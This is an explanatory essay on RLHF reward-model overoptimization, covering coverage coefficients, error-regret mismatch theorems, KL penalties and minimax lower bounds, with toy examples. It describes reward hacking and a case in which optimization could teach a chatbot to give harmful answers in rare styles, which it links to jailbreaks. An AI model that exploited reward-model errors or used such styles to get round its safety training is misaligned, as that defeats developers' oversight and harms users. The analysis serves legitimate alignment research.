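# Do offline coverage lower bounds make reward-model overoptimization unavoidable?

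## Reward models, coverage and what overoptimization means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict how good an answer is. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers get high predicted scores. These scores are only estimates, and developers have often seen them keep rising while the answers got worse. This is called reward-model overoptimization.

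Theory from offline reinforcement learning, which studies learning from a fixed data set with no new judgements, seems to explain overoptimization. It includes minimax lower bounds, which are proofs that every algorithm has at least a certain amount of error on some problem in a stated class. These bounds depend on coverage, meaning how often the data contain the responses that a trained model would give. Where coverage is poor, a reward model can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong about the responses that optimization favours. Whether this makes overoptimization unavoidable depends on how the word is defined, and researchers use it for at least three different quantities.

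### From comparisons to an optimized policy

A policy, such as a language model, assigns a probability to each possible response to a given prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline for statisticians. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate answers that people have written, and the result usually serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Good written answers are expensive, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So the reference policy generates two responses to the same prompt, an annotator picks the better one, and the developers repeat this many thousands of times.

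Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, the quality we care about, and sets the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

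Two responses of equal reward each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95% of the time. The reward model $\hat r$ is the function, usually a neural network, that makes the recorded choices most probable under this formula. The formula depends only on differences in reward, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the fit unchanged, and comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the rewards.

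The last step optimizes a policy against the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the reference:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. As Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain, developers add the penalty in the hope that a policy near the reference will not fit itself to the reward model's mistakes. If the policy can take any form, the objective has an exact solution:

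$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest predicted reward.

In practice, developers approximate this solution with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes the model's weights in small, restricted steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, treating $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. Best-of-N sampling, which can overoptimize as PPO and DPO can, draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest predicted reward, without changing the weights.

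### Regret, error and coverage

Write $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r^*(x,y)]$ for the average true reward, or value, of a policy. The regret of a trained policy $\hat\pi$ is its shortfall against some comparator policy $\pi^*$:

$$\text{regret} = J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi).$$

By default, the comparator is the best policy. The choice of comparator matters because a trained policy can be much worse than the best policy and still clearly better than the reference policy.

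The reward model's quality is its mean squared error on the kind of responses that supplied the data:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big].$$

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use this measure for each prompt separately in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They acknowledge that it may not be the tightest description of a reward model's errors, so bounds based on it can be too pessimistic. It is still the standard choice, and fitting a reward model to comparisons of the reference policy's responses tends to reduce it. Its weakness is that it averages over the reference policy's responses, so a response that the policy gives once in a million attempts adds almost nothing to $\varepsilon^2$ unless the error on it is enormous.

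The coverage coefficient measures how much a given policy relies on such responses:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The coverage coefficient equals 1, its smallest possible value, for the reference policy. For a policy that always gives one particular response, it is 1 divided by the probability that the reference policy gives that response. A large coefficient therefore means that the data rarely contain the responses the policy gives.

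### One prompt, three responses

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only three possible responses, an ordinary one (A), a good one (B) and a bad one (C).

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.989 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.010 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 1.1 |

The reward model is exactly right about A and B, which together make up 99.9% of what the reference policy produces. Its whole error comes from C:

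$$\varepsilon^2 = 0.001 \times (1.1 - 0)^2 = 0.00121.$$

The reference policy has a value of $0.989 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 0 = 0.5045$. The best policy always answers B, for a value of 1 and a coverage coefficient of $1/0.01 = 100$. A policy that always answers C has a value of 0 and a coefficient of $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$. Multiplying this coefficient by the average squared error under the reference policy gives $1{,}000 \times 0.00121 = 1.21 = 1.1^2$, which is the squared error on answer C. In general, a policy's average squared error is at most its coefficient times the average under the reference policy.

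Even careful developers can make a mistake like the one about C. Suppose they collect 500 comparisons, which contain 1,000 sampled responses. They can expect B to appear about ten times and C about once, with a 37% chance that C never appears. If C appears once, paired with A, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 38% chance that the annotator prefers C.

The reward model would still look reliable, since its scores correlate with the true rewards at about 0.78 over the reference policy's responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a similar case, with three outputs of probability 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The scores again track quality across the two common outputs, but the rare output, which is the worst of the three, gets the highest score, 0.64 against 0.62 for the next highest.

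### Three meanings of overoptimization

Applying the exact solution for $\pi_\beta$ to the example shows what happens as the penalty weakens and optimization presses harder.

| Penalty β | Predicted reward | True reward | Gap | Regret against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5056 | 0.5045 | 0.0011 | 0.4955 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
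| 0.02 | 1.09 | 0.06 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Towards 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 1 |

The gap is the difference between a policy's predicted reward and its true reward. Here it widens at every step, including the early steps where the policy is improving. A gap can also be harmless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a reward model that overestimates every reward by the same constant. If the model in the example overrated all three responses by 0.6, its squared error would be 0.36, about 300 times larger than before, but it would rank the responses correctly and optimization would lead to B. Comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards, so a gap is meaningful only after the two scales have been aligned.

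Regret against the best policy, by contrast, measures the reward a policy misses by not being optimal. It is large even before optimization, when the reference policy falls 0.4955 short because it seldom answers B. A policy could therefore improve throughout training, or never change, and still satisfy a proof that regret must stay above some value.

Decline is a fall in true reward as optimization continues. In the example, true reward peaks at about 0.71, near $\beta = 0.08$, and falls as $\beta$ decreases further. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines overoptimization this way, as a regime where raising the predicted reward strictly lowers the true one. A stricter test is whether the policy ends up worse than it began. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when the proxy reward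 correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than that base policy. At $\beta = 0.05$, true reward in the example has declined to 0.57, which is still above the starting policy's 0.5045. It falls below that starting value once $\beta$ is less than about 0.044. The stricter failure also occurred in the paper's language-model experiment, which used a large reward model as the true reward. Optimization without any penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16.

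Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of collecting many human labels, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which they held back a tenth for validation. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest and optimized against these with PPO and with best-of-N. The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, $d(\alpha - \gamma d)$ fitted the gold score for best-of-N and $d(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$ fitted it for PPO, where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\gamma)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. They chose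 the best-of-N formula using runs with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results of runs with N up to 60,000. Larger reward models gave higher peaks and gentler falls. These measurements come from one family of models with an artificial judge, and they show that decline happens under ordinary methods but not that it is unavoidable. Aouad and colleagues have since extended the scaling law to include the amount of preference data.

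The three quantities differ in the example, but the literature often conflates them. Huang, Zhan and colleagues first describe overoptimization as a decline in quality during training. Their main theorem, which they present as robustness to overoptimization, bounds regret against policies that the data cover. In the proof, the term they label overoptimization is the amount by which the training objective overestimates the trained policy. Each usage is reasonable in context, but a theorem about one quantity does not settle questions about another, and the dispute over whether overoptimization is unavoidable depends on which quantity is meant.

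### The question

Suppose a reward model has small but nonzero error $\varepsilon^2$ on responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and we have a fixed set of comparisons between such responses. Suppose also that some policies, including good ones, have large coverage coefficients. One claim is that no offline algorithm can guarantee low regret against the policies that the data don't cover. Another is that optimizing a policy against the reward model for long enough must lower the policy's true reward, whatever the algorithm. The question is whether the lower bounds that establish the first claim also establish the second.

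The second claim has serious defenders, but not all of them base it on coverage. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls over-optimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward signal is itself a learned model. By over-optimization, he means that the true objective gets better and then worse. The coverage argument supplies a mechanism for that view. Data from the reference policy contain little information about rare responses, and optimization can make those responses common.

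Huang, Zhan and colleagues ask whether overoptimization is information-theoretic, meaning that the data contain too little information to avoid it, or algorithmic, meaning that existing methods use the data inefficiently. They lean towards the second answer and propose a more cautious objective that penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily than KL does. Another reply is that reward models compute scores from features of a response, so judgements about common responses can determine the score of a rare one that shares those features. Other work replaces worst-case analysis with an assumption about how true rewards are distributed. Aouad and colleagues, for example, model them as independent draws from a bell curve. The remaining reply is to stop relying on a fixed data set. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), collecting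 new comparisons on the current policy's responses, in large enough batches, improves coverage from one round to the next.

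## The case that low reward-model error cannot guarantee low regret

Before optimizing a policy against a reward model, developers usually check the model's error on held-out data similar to its training data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough error on such data guarantees low regret for the optimized policy, as long as every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data. But they also proved that, for any error level fixed in advance, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model to reach that level and still produce a policy with high regret. They call this an error-regret mismatch, and they found that similar problems persist when training includes a penalty such as KL.

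### Safe and unsafe data

The theorems cover tasks with many steps, but RLHF theory usually treats a language model's task as a single step, in which the model receives a prompt $x$ and gives a complete response $y$. A data distribution $D$ gives the probability of each prompt–response pair in the reward model's training data. If the reference policy supplies the responses, the probability of a pair is the prompt's probability times $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$.

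The central definition, which Lukas Fluri sets out in a summary of the paper, involves two numbers: the largest error $\varepsilon$ that we will tolerate and the regret $L$ that we want to stay below. A distribution $D$ is safe for these numbers if every reward model that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)|}{\mathrm{range}(r^*)}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

has only optimal policies with regret below $L$. The range is the highest true reward minus the lowest. Any other distribution is unsafe, so one bad reward model with low error is enough to make $D$ unsafe.

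This $\varepsilon$ bounds a mean absolute error, whereas the $\varepsilon$ in the mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ is the root mean squared error, which is always at least as large. Regret is also rescaled to run from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The regrets in the example with an ordinary response A, a good response B and a bad response C stay the same, because true rewards there already run from 0 to 1.

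Reward models in RLHF learn from comparisons, not from the true rewards used in the definition. But according to Fluri's summary, the error defined above puts an upper limit on the loss for many common training objectives. A reward model with low error therefore also does well on those objectives, so the negative results carry over to them.

### A guarantee that depends on the rarest response

The first result shows that if every prompt–response pair has positive probability in the data, then for any $L > 0$, a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes the distribution safe (Theorem 3.1). When the average error is small, the error can be large only on rare pairs. If the rarest pair has probability $p$, an average error of $\varepsilon$ allows an error of at most $\varepsilon/p$ on any one pair, as a fraction of the reward range. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the reward model must become accurate on every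 pair, and eventually the policy with the highest predicted reward must have low regret.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a short proof that accuracy everywhere is enough for low regret. Suppose every policy's predicted value is within $\delta$ of its true value. The best policy's true value is then at most $\delta$ above its predicted value, which cannot exceed the predicted value of the policy that optimization selects. The selected policy's predicted value is at most $\delta$ above its true value, so the regret is at most $2\delta$. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, we can set $\delta = \varepsilon/p$, and regret stays below $L$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $pL/2$.

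Fluri and colleagues improve the constant. By their Proposition 3.2, $D$ is safe in a one-step task if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)}{\mathrm{range}(r^*)}\cdot \min_{x,y} D(x,y)\cdot L.$$

Tasks with many steps add a factor that depends on how heavily they discount future rewards.

In the three-response example, the rarest response is C, with probability 0.001, and the ratio of ranges is 1. To guarantee a regret below $L = 0.5$, the formula requires $\varepsilon < 0.001 \times 0.5/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.00035$. The reward model overrates C by 1.1, so its mean absolute error is $0.001 \times 1.1 = 0.0011$, about three times the threshold. The policy that maximizes this model's score always answers C and has a regret of 1.

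The formula somewhat underestimates the threshold here. To make C look as good as B, an error must add 1 to C's score, which raises the average error by 0.001. Making A look as good as B raises it by at least 0.005, so the exact threshold is 0.001. Fluri and colleagues show that, in general, the formula is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt 2$. The example has exactly that gap at $L = 1$, where the formula gives 0.00071 and the true threshold is still 0.001.

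For language models, the threshold is impractically small because it is below the probability of the least likely response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most about $10^{-470}$. No developer could train a reward model to that accuracy, or even check it. If a group of responses has a combined probability of one in a billion, a test on a million responses has only a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

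Liu and colleagues point out that, after optimization, the error that matters is the error at the selected response. Some measures are better guides to regret than average error on the data. *STARC* (2023) introduces distances between reward functions that bound worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for two reward functions to rank policies similarly. But computing such a distance requires both functions, and developers know the true reward only through judgements of the responses they sampled.

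### Bad policies that the data rarely show

Theorem 3.1 fixes the data distribution first and then sets an error small enough for that distribution. A developer is more likely to fix a target error first and then choose the data. By Proposition 3.3, the data are unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and the responses it can produce have a combined probability below $\varepsilon$ in the data.

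The reward model that fails assigns every response the bad policy can produce the highest true reward of any response to any prompt, and scores all other responses correctly. Each changed score is off by at most the full reward range, and the changed responses have a combined probability below $\varepsilon$, so the normalized error is also below $\varepsilon$. Yet the bad policy gets the top score on every prompt, so it is optimal for this reward model.

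In the example, the policy that always answers C has a regret of 1, and C has a probability of 0.001. The data are therefore unsafe at $\varepsilon = 0.0011$, even if we only require a regret below 1. The condition also implies poor coverage, because a policy whose possible responses have a combined probability below $\varepsilon$ has a coverage coefficient above $1/\varepsilon$. The coefficient for C is 1,000, which is above $1/0.0011 \approx 909$.

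One limitation of the proposition is that it counts every response a policy could give, however rarely. A language model that samples freely can in principle give any response, so its possible responses include all of the responses in the data and the condition never holds. The condition does hold for policies that always choose one response, or one of a few, for each prompt, and unpenalized optimization leads to such policies.

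If there are enough bad policies, every data distribution is unsafe (Corollary 3.4). Suppose the target error is $\varepsilon$ and at least $1/\varepsilon$ policies each have a regret of $L$ or more, with no two sharing a response to any prompt. Their probabilities in the data cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one of them has a probability of $\varepsilon$ or less. A reward model can overrate that policy and still keep its error within the target. With a target error of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough.

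For unpenalized optimization, Fluri and colleagues also found an exact test. Whether $D$ is safe depends only on whether its probabilities satisfy a certain set of linear inequalities (Theorem 3.5). In the three-response example with $L = 0.5$, these reduce to

$$D(A) > 2\varepsilon, \qquad D(B) > 2\varepsilon, \qquad D(C) > \varepsilon.$$

A and B appear in the conditions because always answering A has a regret of exactly 0.5, and an error of 0.5 on either response is enough to make A look as good as B. At $\varepsilon = 0.0011$, the reference policy's data fail only the condition on C. Raising C's share of the data from 0.001 to 0.002 would make the data safe, because a reward model with this average error could no longer overrate C by enough. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ or above, no distribution can satisfy all three conditions, since the probabilities would have to add up to more than 1. Corollary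 3.4 establishes this only for $\varepsilon \geq 0.5$, because it can be applied to only two bad policies here (always A and always C).

Adding a few more samples of C is easy, but a developer has to know that C is the response to add. In general, the inequalities depend on the true reward and on which policies have high regret, and developers run RLHF because they don't know these things. Fluri's summary therefore limits the test to theoretical analysis and toy examples.

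### Rare styles of harmful answer

Fluri's summary connects the theorems to language models with the example of a chatbot meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Its developers train a reward model to score refusals highly and helpful answers poorly when a request is unsafe, such as how to build a bomb. But a harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in any of a large number of languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one of these styles will hardly ever appear in the training data, so the reward model could score harmful answers in that style highly with almost no effect on the average error. Optimization could then lead the chatbot to give those answers.

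The example also suggests how the conditions of Corollary 3.4 could hold. If we assign one policy to each style, the policies share no responses. Ten independent yes-or-no choices about format give 1,024 styles, enough for a target error of 0.1%. Fluri argues that such conditions are not that uncommon.

However, a long list of styles is not enough for that step, because regret averages over all prompts. A policy that gives harmful answers to unsafe requests and excellent answers to everything else may have low regret if unsafe requests are rare and the true reward does not penalize harm very heavily. The corollary requires policies whose regret reaches $L$. The example is more convincing if we consider only unsafe requests, or if a single harmful answer lowers the true reward far more than an ordinary mistake does.

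There is evidence that reward models react to style. To create *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered a standard benchmark in 28 ways, most of which should not affect which of two answers is better. They changed the wording, added typing errors, put text in quotation marks and swapped the formats of right and wrong answers to mathematics problems. The ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance, and the format swap alone could lower accuracy from above 95% to 73%. On safety questions, the accuracy of a reward model they trained in the standard way fell from 84.6% to 75.3%.

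Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. Altering the safety questions lowered this model's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for the standard model. But the new model was less accurate on the original questions, and its accuracy on the altered ones was 73.1%, slightly below the standard model's. On altered versions of difficult chat questions, the new model was more accurate, with 57.7% compared with 54.1%.

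Reward models show a similar weakness with languages, the other kind of style in the example. *mR3* (2025) reports that existing reward models perform worse in other languages than in English. The problem may be shrinking, since two newer models in *CroCo* (2026) outperformed earlier baselines on a benchmark translated into 23 languages. But the argument needs only one style that nobody thought to include in the benchmark.

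These experiments make it plausible that a reward model will mis-score answers in an unfamiliar style. They don't establish that it will score a harmful answer in that style above a refusal, or that a policy will produce such an answer during training. Whether an answer full of cat emojis gets a very different score from the same answer with spaces also depends on how the reward model generalizes.

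### Why a KL penalty does not restore the guarantee

The KL penalty could help prevent such failures because it discourages switching to rare responses. Fluri and colleagues begin their analysis of penalties with another positive result. Suppose that the penalty is smallest at the reference policy, and that the reference policy does not already maximize the true reward minus the penalty. If every prompt–response pair has positive probability in the data, then a small enough reward-model error guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy (Theorem 4.1).

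The theorem cannot guarantee arbitrarily low regret because the penalty keeps the policy from fully maximizing reward even when the rewards are exactly right. In the example with $\beta = 0.2$, optimizing the true reward with the penalty would give a policy with a value of 0.555 and a regret of 0.445.

The negative result again fixes the error in advance. Theorem 4.2 shows that the data are unsafe if they give a combined probability of at most $\varepsilon/(1+K)$ to the responses of a policy that always gives the worst response. The finite constant $K$ depends on the task, the target regret and the penalty, but not on the data. A reward model can overrate these bad responses enough to overcome the penalty, and its average error stays low if they are rare enough in the data.

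In RLHF, the reference policy both supplies the data and defines the penalty, so switching to a response that is rarer in the data incurs a larger penalty. But the penalty for always giving one response $y$ is $\beta \log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, which grows only logarithmically as $y$ becomes rarer. Overestimating the reward of $y$ adds $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ times the size of the overestimate to the average error, and this contribution shrinks in proportion to the response's probability. The reward model can therefore overrate a rare enough response by more than the penalty and still have a tiny average error.

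The next table applies this to C with $\beta = 0.2$. It shows how the predicted reward for C at which the penalized policy reaches a regret of 0.9 changes as C becomes rarer. A takes up the remaining probability, and both A and B are scored correctly.

| Reference probability of C | Penalty for always answering C | Predicted reward needed for C | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
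| $10^{-3}$ | 1.38 | 2.21 | $2.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | $4.9 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | 2.76 | 3.59 | $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | 4.14 | 4.97 | $5.0 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |

Each time C becomes a thousand times rarer, the overestimate has to grow by about 1.4, while the mean absolute error falls by a factor of more than 600. A heavier penalty does not remove the problem. At $\beta = 1$, the penalty is so strong that even exact rewards would raise the policy's value only from 0.5045 to about 0.508. Yet with C at its original probability of 0.001, a predicted reward of 8.8 for C still produces a regret of 0.9, with a mean absolute error of only 0.0088.

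Theorem 6.1 turns this into a general result about RLHF. It measures the reward model by how closely its predicted choice probabilities match those of the annotators, on pairs of responses from the reference policy. The reference policy must give every response some positive probability, and for each prompt there must be at least one response that is both bad enough and rare enough. "Bad enough" means a true reward below

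$$(1-L)\max_y r^*(x,y) + L \min_y r^*(x,y),$$

which is 0.5 in the example when $L = 0.5$. "Rare enough" depends on the permitted error, the rewards and the strength of the penalty. When these conditions hold, the reference policy's data are unsafe for RLHF, whatever the distribution of prompts. Fluri's summary argues that real models are likely to meet the conditions, because the number of possible responses is very large and a language model puts most of its probability on a tiny fraction of them.

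The failure is hard to detect from comparison data. In the first row of the table, the reward model predicts that C beats A 85% of the time, when the true figure is 38%. But only about one pair in 500 contains C, so the average log loss on comparisons is only about 0.0011 nats above its minimum of roughly 0.69.

The size of the overestimate matters a great deal once there is a penalty. In the three-output example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the rare output's predicted reward is only 0.02 above the next highest. Penalized training concentrates on the rare output as the penalty shrinks to zero, but that output becomes more likely than its closest rival only when the penalty's weight is below about 0.006. The failures in the table need predicted rewards far above any true reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart*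 that a bounded reward function rules out a related failure of KL penalties.

### What "unsafe" does and does not imply

Under the definition, data are unsafe if at least one low-error reward model leads to a bad policy, even if that model is unlikely. In the three-response example, the data are unsafe because a low-error model can score C at 1.1. They would still be unsafe if training produced a model that scored C at −1.1, which would have the same mean absolute error of 0.0011 but would lead to B when optimized against.

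Fluri says explicitly that the paper treats reward learning and policy optimization as black boxes and does not consider how likely training is to produce the bad reward model, because this seemed the only tractable assumption. The summary then presents Theorem 6.1 as evidence that the specific biases of RLHF do not remove the problem. The theorem shows this for the training loss and the KL penalty, which it takes into account. But the proof allows any reward model with a low enough loss, including ones that a neural network trained on real comparisons might never learn, so it leaves open whether the way neural networks generalize makes the bad cases rare.

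The definition also assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for the reward model or the penalized objective, but real training stops before that point. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model of training, errors on responses with a low enough initial probability barely change the policy within a fixed training time.

Despite these limits, the theorems show that a policy can end up worse than it began, even when its reward model has very low error and its training includes a KL penalty. This is possible because the target $L$ can be higher than the policy's starting regret. In the example, the reference policy has a regret of 0.4955, and the failures in the table reach 0.9. The theorems prove only that such a decline can happen (in Fluri's summary, RLHF "might make your policy worse"), and Theorem 4.1 identifies conditions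 under which the trained policy must improve. The theorems also cover only methods that maximize one learned reward, with or without a penalty, so a bound on every possible algorithm needs a different proof.

Fluri suggests that the results could explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. A reward model that overrates a rare style of harmful answer could have that effect. But a jailbreak could equally work because its prompt is unlike anything in training, without any optimization towards a mistaken score. According to the summary, nobody has determined how many of the errors seen in practice are due to the worst-case failures, and deep learning "is known for performing better than the worst-case in many settings".

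The summary calls the results weak evidence that current alignment techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use, and it argues that deploying AI where it could do real harm "necessitates some minimal guarantees about their safety". This is a reasonable standard where a single rare failure could be very harmful, and low average error on the training distribution does not meet it. A system without such a guarantee will not necessarily fail, though, and a developer whose product can tolerate occasional bad answers may reasonably rely on tests of the optimized policy itself.

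## What the lower bounds prove about every offline algorithm

The theorems about unsafe data apply to procedures that maximize one learned reward, with or without a penalty. Minimax lower bounds apply to every possible way of turning a fixed data set into a policy. They therefore also cover procedures a developer might use to avoid the theorems' conclusions, such as ignoring rare responses, combining several reward models or declining to optimize when unsure.

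*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) expresses a minimax lower bound as the minimum amount of data needed to solve every problem in the class. With less data, every algorithm fails on some problem, but different algorithms can fail on different problems. A minimax proof has to consider at least two problems, because on any single problem an algorithm that happens to output the best policy has no regret.

A proof that one algorithm fails is much weaker than a lower bound that holds for every algorithm. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the learner picks the response with the highest average reward in the data. The best response makes up about 91% of the data and always earns the same reward. A huge number of other responses share the rest, so few of them appear more than once. Each of these earns either slightly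 more than the best response or nothing, with equal probability. Almost certainly, some response that appeared only once earned the higher amount, and the learner picks it. The learner's expected regret can be close to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with a very large data set, because the number of alternatives grows with the data. A learner that gives little weight to an average based on one observation avoids this mistake, so the failure comes from the selection rule and not from the data.

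### Two worlds that look the same

To see how a bound can cover every algorithm, suppose that a prompt has two possible responses. The reference policy gives the common one with probability $1-p$ and the rare one with probability $p$. The learner knows that the common response's true reward is 1/2. The reward model also scores the rare response at 1/2, but that response's true reward is $1/2 + \Delta$ in a good world and $1/2 - \Delta$ in a bad world.

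The reward model has the same mean squared error in both worlds:

$$\varepsilon^2 = p\,\Delta^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt p}.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$, $\Delta$ is about 0.32. The reward model's error on the rare response is then about 32 times its root mean squared error of 0.01.

The learner receives the same reference policy and the same reward model in both worlds, so it must give the rare response with the same probability $q$ in both. In the good world, the best policy always gives the rare response, and the learner's regret is $(1-q)\Delta$. In the bad world, the best policy always gives the common response, and the regret is $q\Delta$. These add up to $\Delta$, so the larger one is at least half of that:

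$$\max\{(1-q)\Delta,\; q\Delta\} \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2} = \frac12\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \frac1p.$$

Here $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the policy that always gives the rare response. It equals 1,000 in the example, which makes the unavoidable regret about 0.16. The learner reaches this minimum by choosing each of the two responses with probability 1/2.

The bound holds however the learner chooses $q$, so a larger network or more computing power cannot help. It holds even if the learner knows the value of $\varepsilon^2$ and exactly what the two worlds are. Only information about the rare response's reward would reduce the bound.

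If the rare response were ten times as common and $\varepsilon^2$ stayed the same, the unavoidable regret would fall from 0.16 to 0.05. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, $\Delta$ cannot exceed 1/2. It reaches that limit when $p = 4\varepsilon^2 = 0.0004$, so the unavoidable regret stays at 1/4 for even rarer responses.

### A few noisy judgements

In the example, the learner starts with a finished reward model. In practice, it would also have the data, which might contain a few judgements of the rare response. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a bound for a learner that receives $N$ responses, each with a noisy reward. Their proof also uses two worlds. Every recorded reward is 0 or 1. The common response gets a reward of 1 with probability $1/2$ in both worlds, while the rare response gets it slightly more often in one world and slightly less often in the other.

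They measure coverage by the largest ratio between a policy's probabilities and those in the data, where $C^\pi$ uses an average ratio. The two measures agree for a policy that always gives the same response. If $C^*$ is the coefficient of the best policy and is at least 2, then every algorithm has an expected regret of at least a constant times

$$\min\left(1,\ \sqrt{\frac{C^*}{N}}\right)$$

on some problem in the class (Theorem 2).

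We can see where the square root comes from by counting. If $N = 10{,}000$ and $C^* = 1{,}000$, the rare response appears about ten times. The average of its ten rewards has a standard error of about 0.16, and four times as much data would halve that error. Suppose the rare response gets a reward of 1 either 66% of the time or 34% of the time. With ten observations, the learner can do no better than go with the majority and toss a coin if there is a tie. It will still be wrong about 16% of the time, and each mistake lowers expected reward by 0.16, so the expected regret is about 0.025.

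This is consistent with the bound stated in terms of reward-model error. When the learner estimates each response's reward separately, the mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, so $\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}$ and $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ shrink at the same rate.

The square-root bound no longer applies when the best response makes up more than half of the data. A learner given this information can choose the most frequent response, and its expected regret then falls exponentially as the data grow. A language model's best response to an open-ended prompt will rarely be that common.

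### A bound for any reference policy

The two-world example has a specially chosen reference policy. Proposition 2.3 of Huang, Block and colleagues applies to any reference policy and any prompt. Choose a coverage level $C^*$ of at least 16 that some policy reaches. For every algorithm, there is then a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error at most $\varepsilon^2$, and a comparator policy with a coefficient of at most $C^*$ such that

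$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \frac14\sqrt{C^*\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $C^* = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$, this gives a regret of about 0.08, half of what the two-world argument gives. The constant is smaller because the bound applies to every reference policy.

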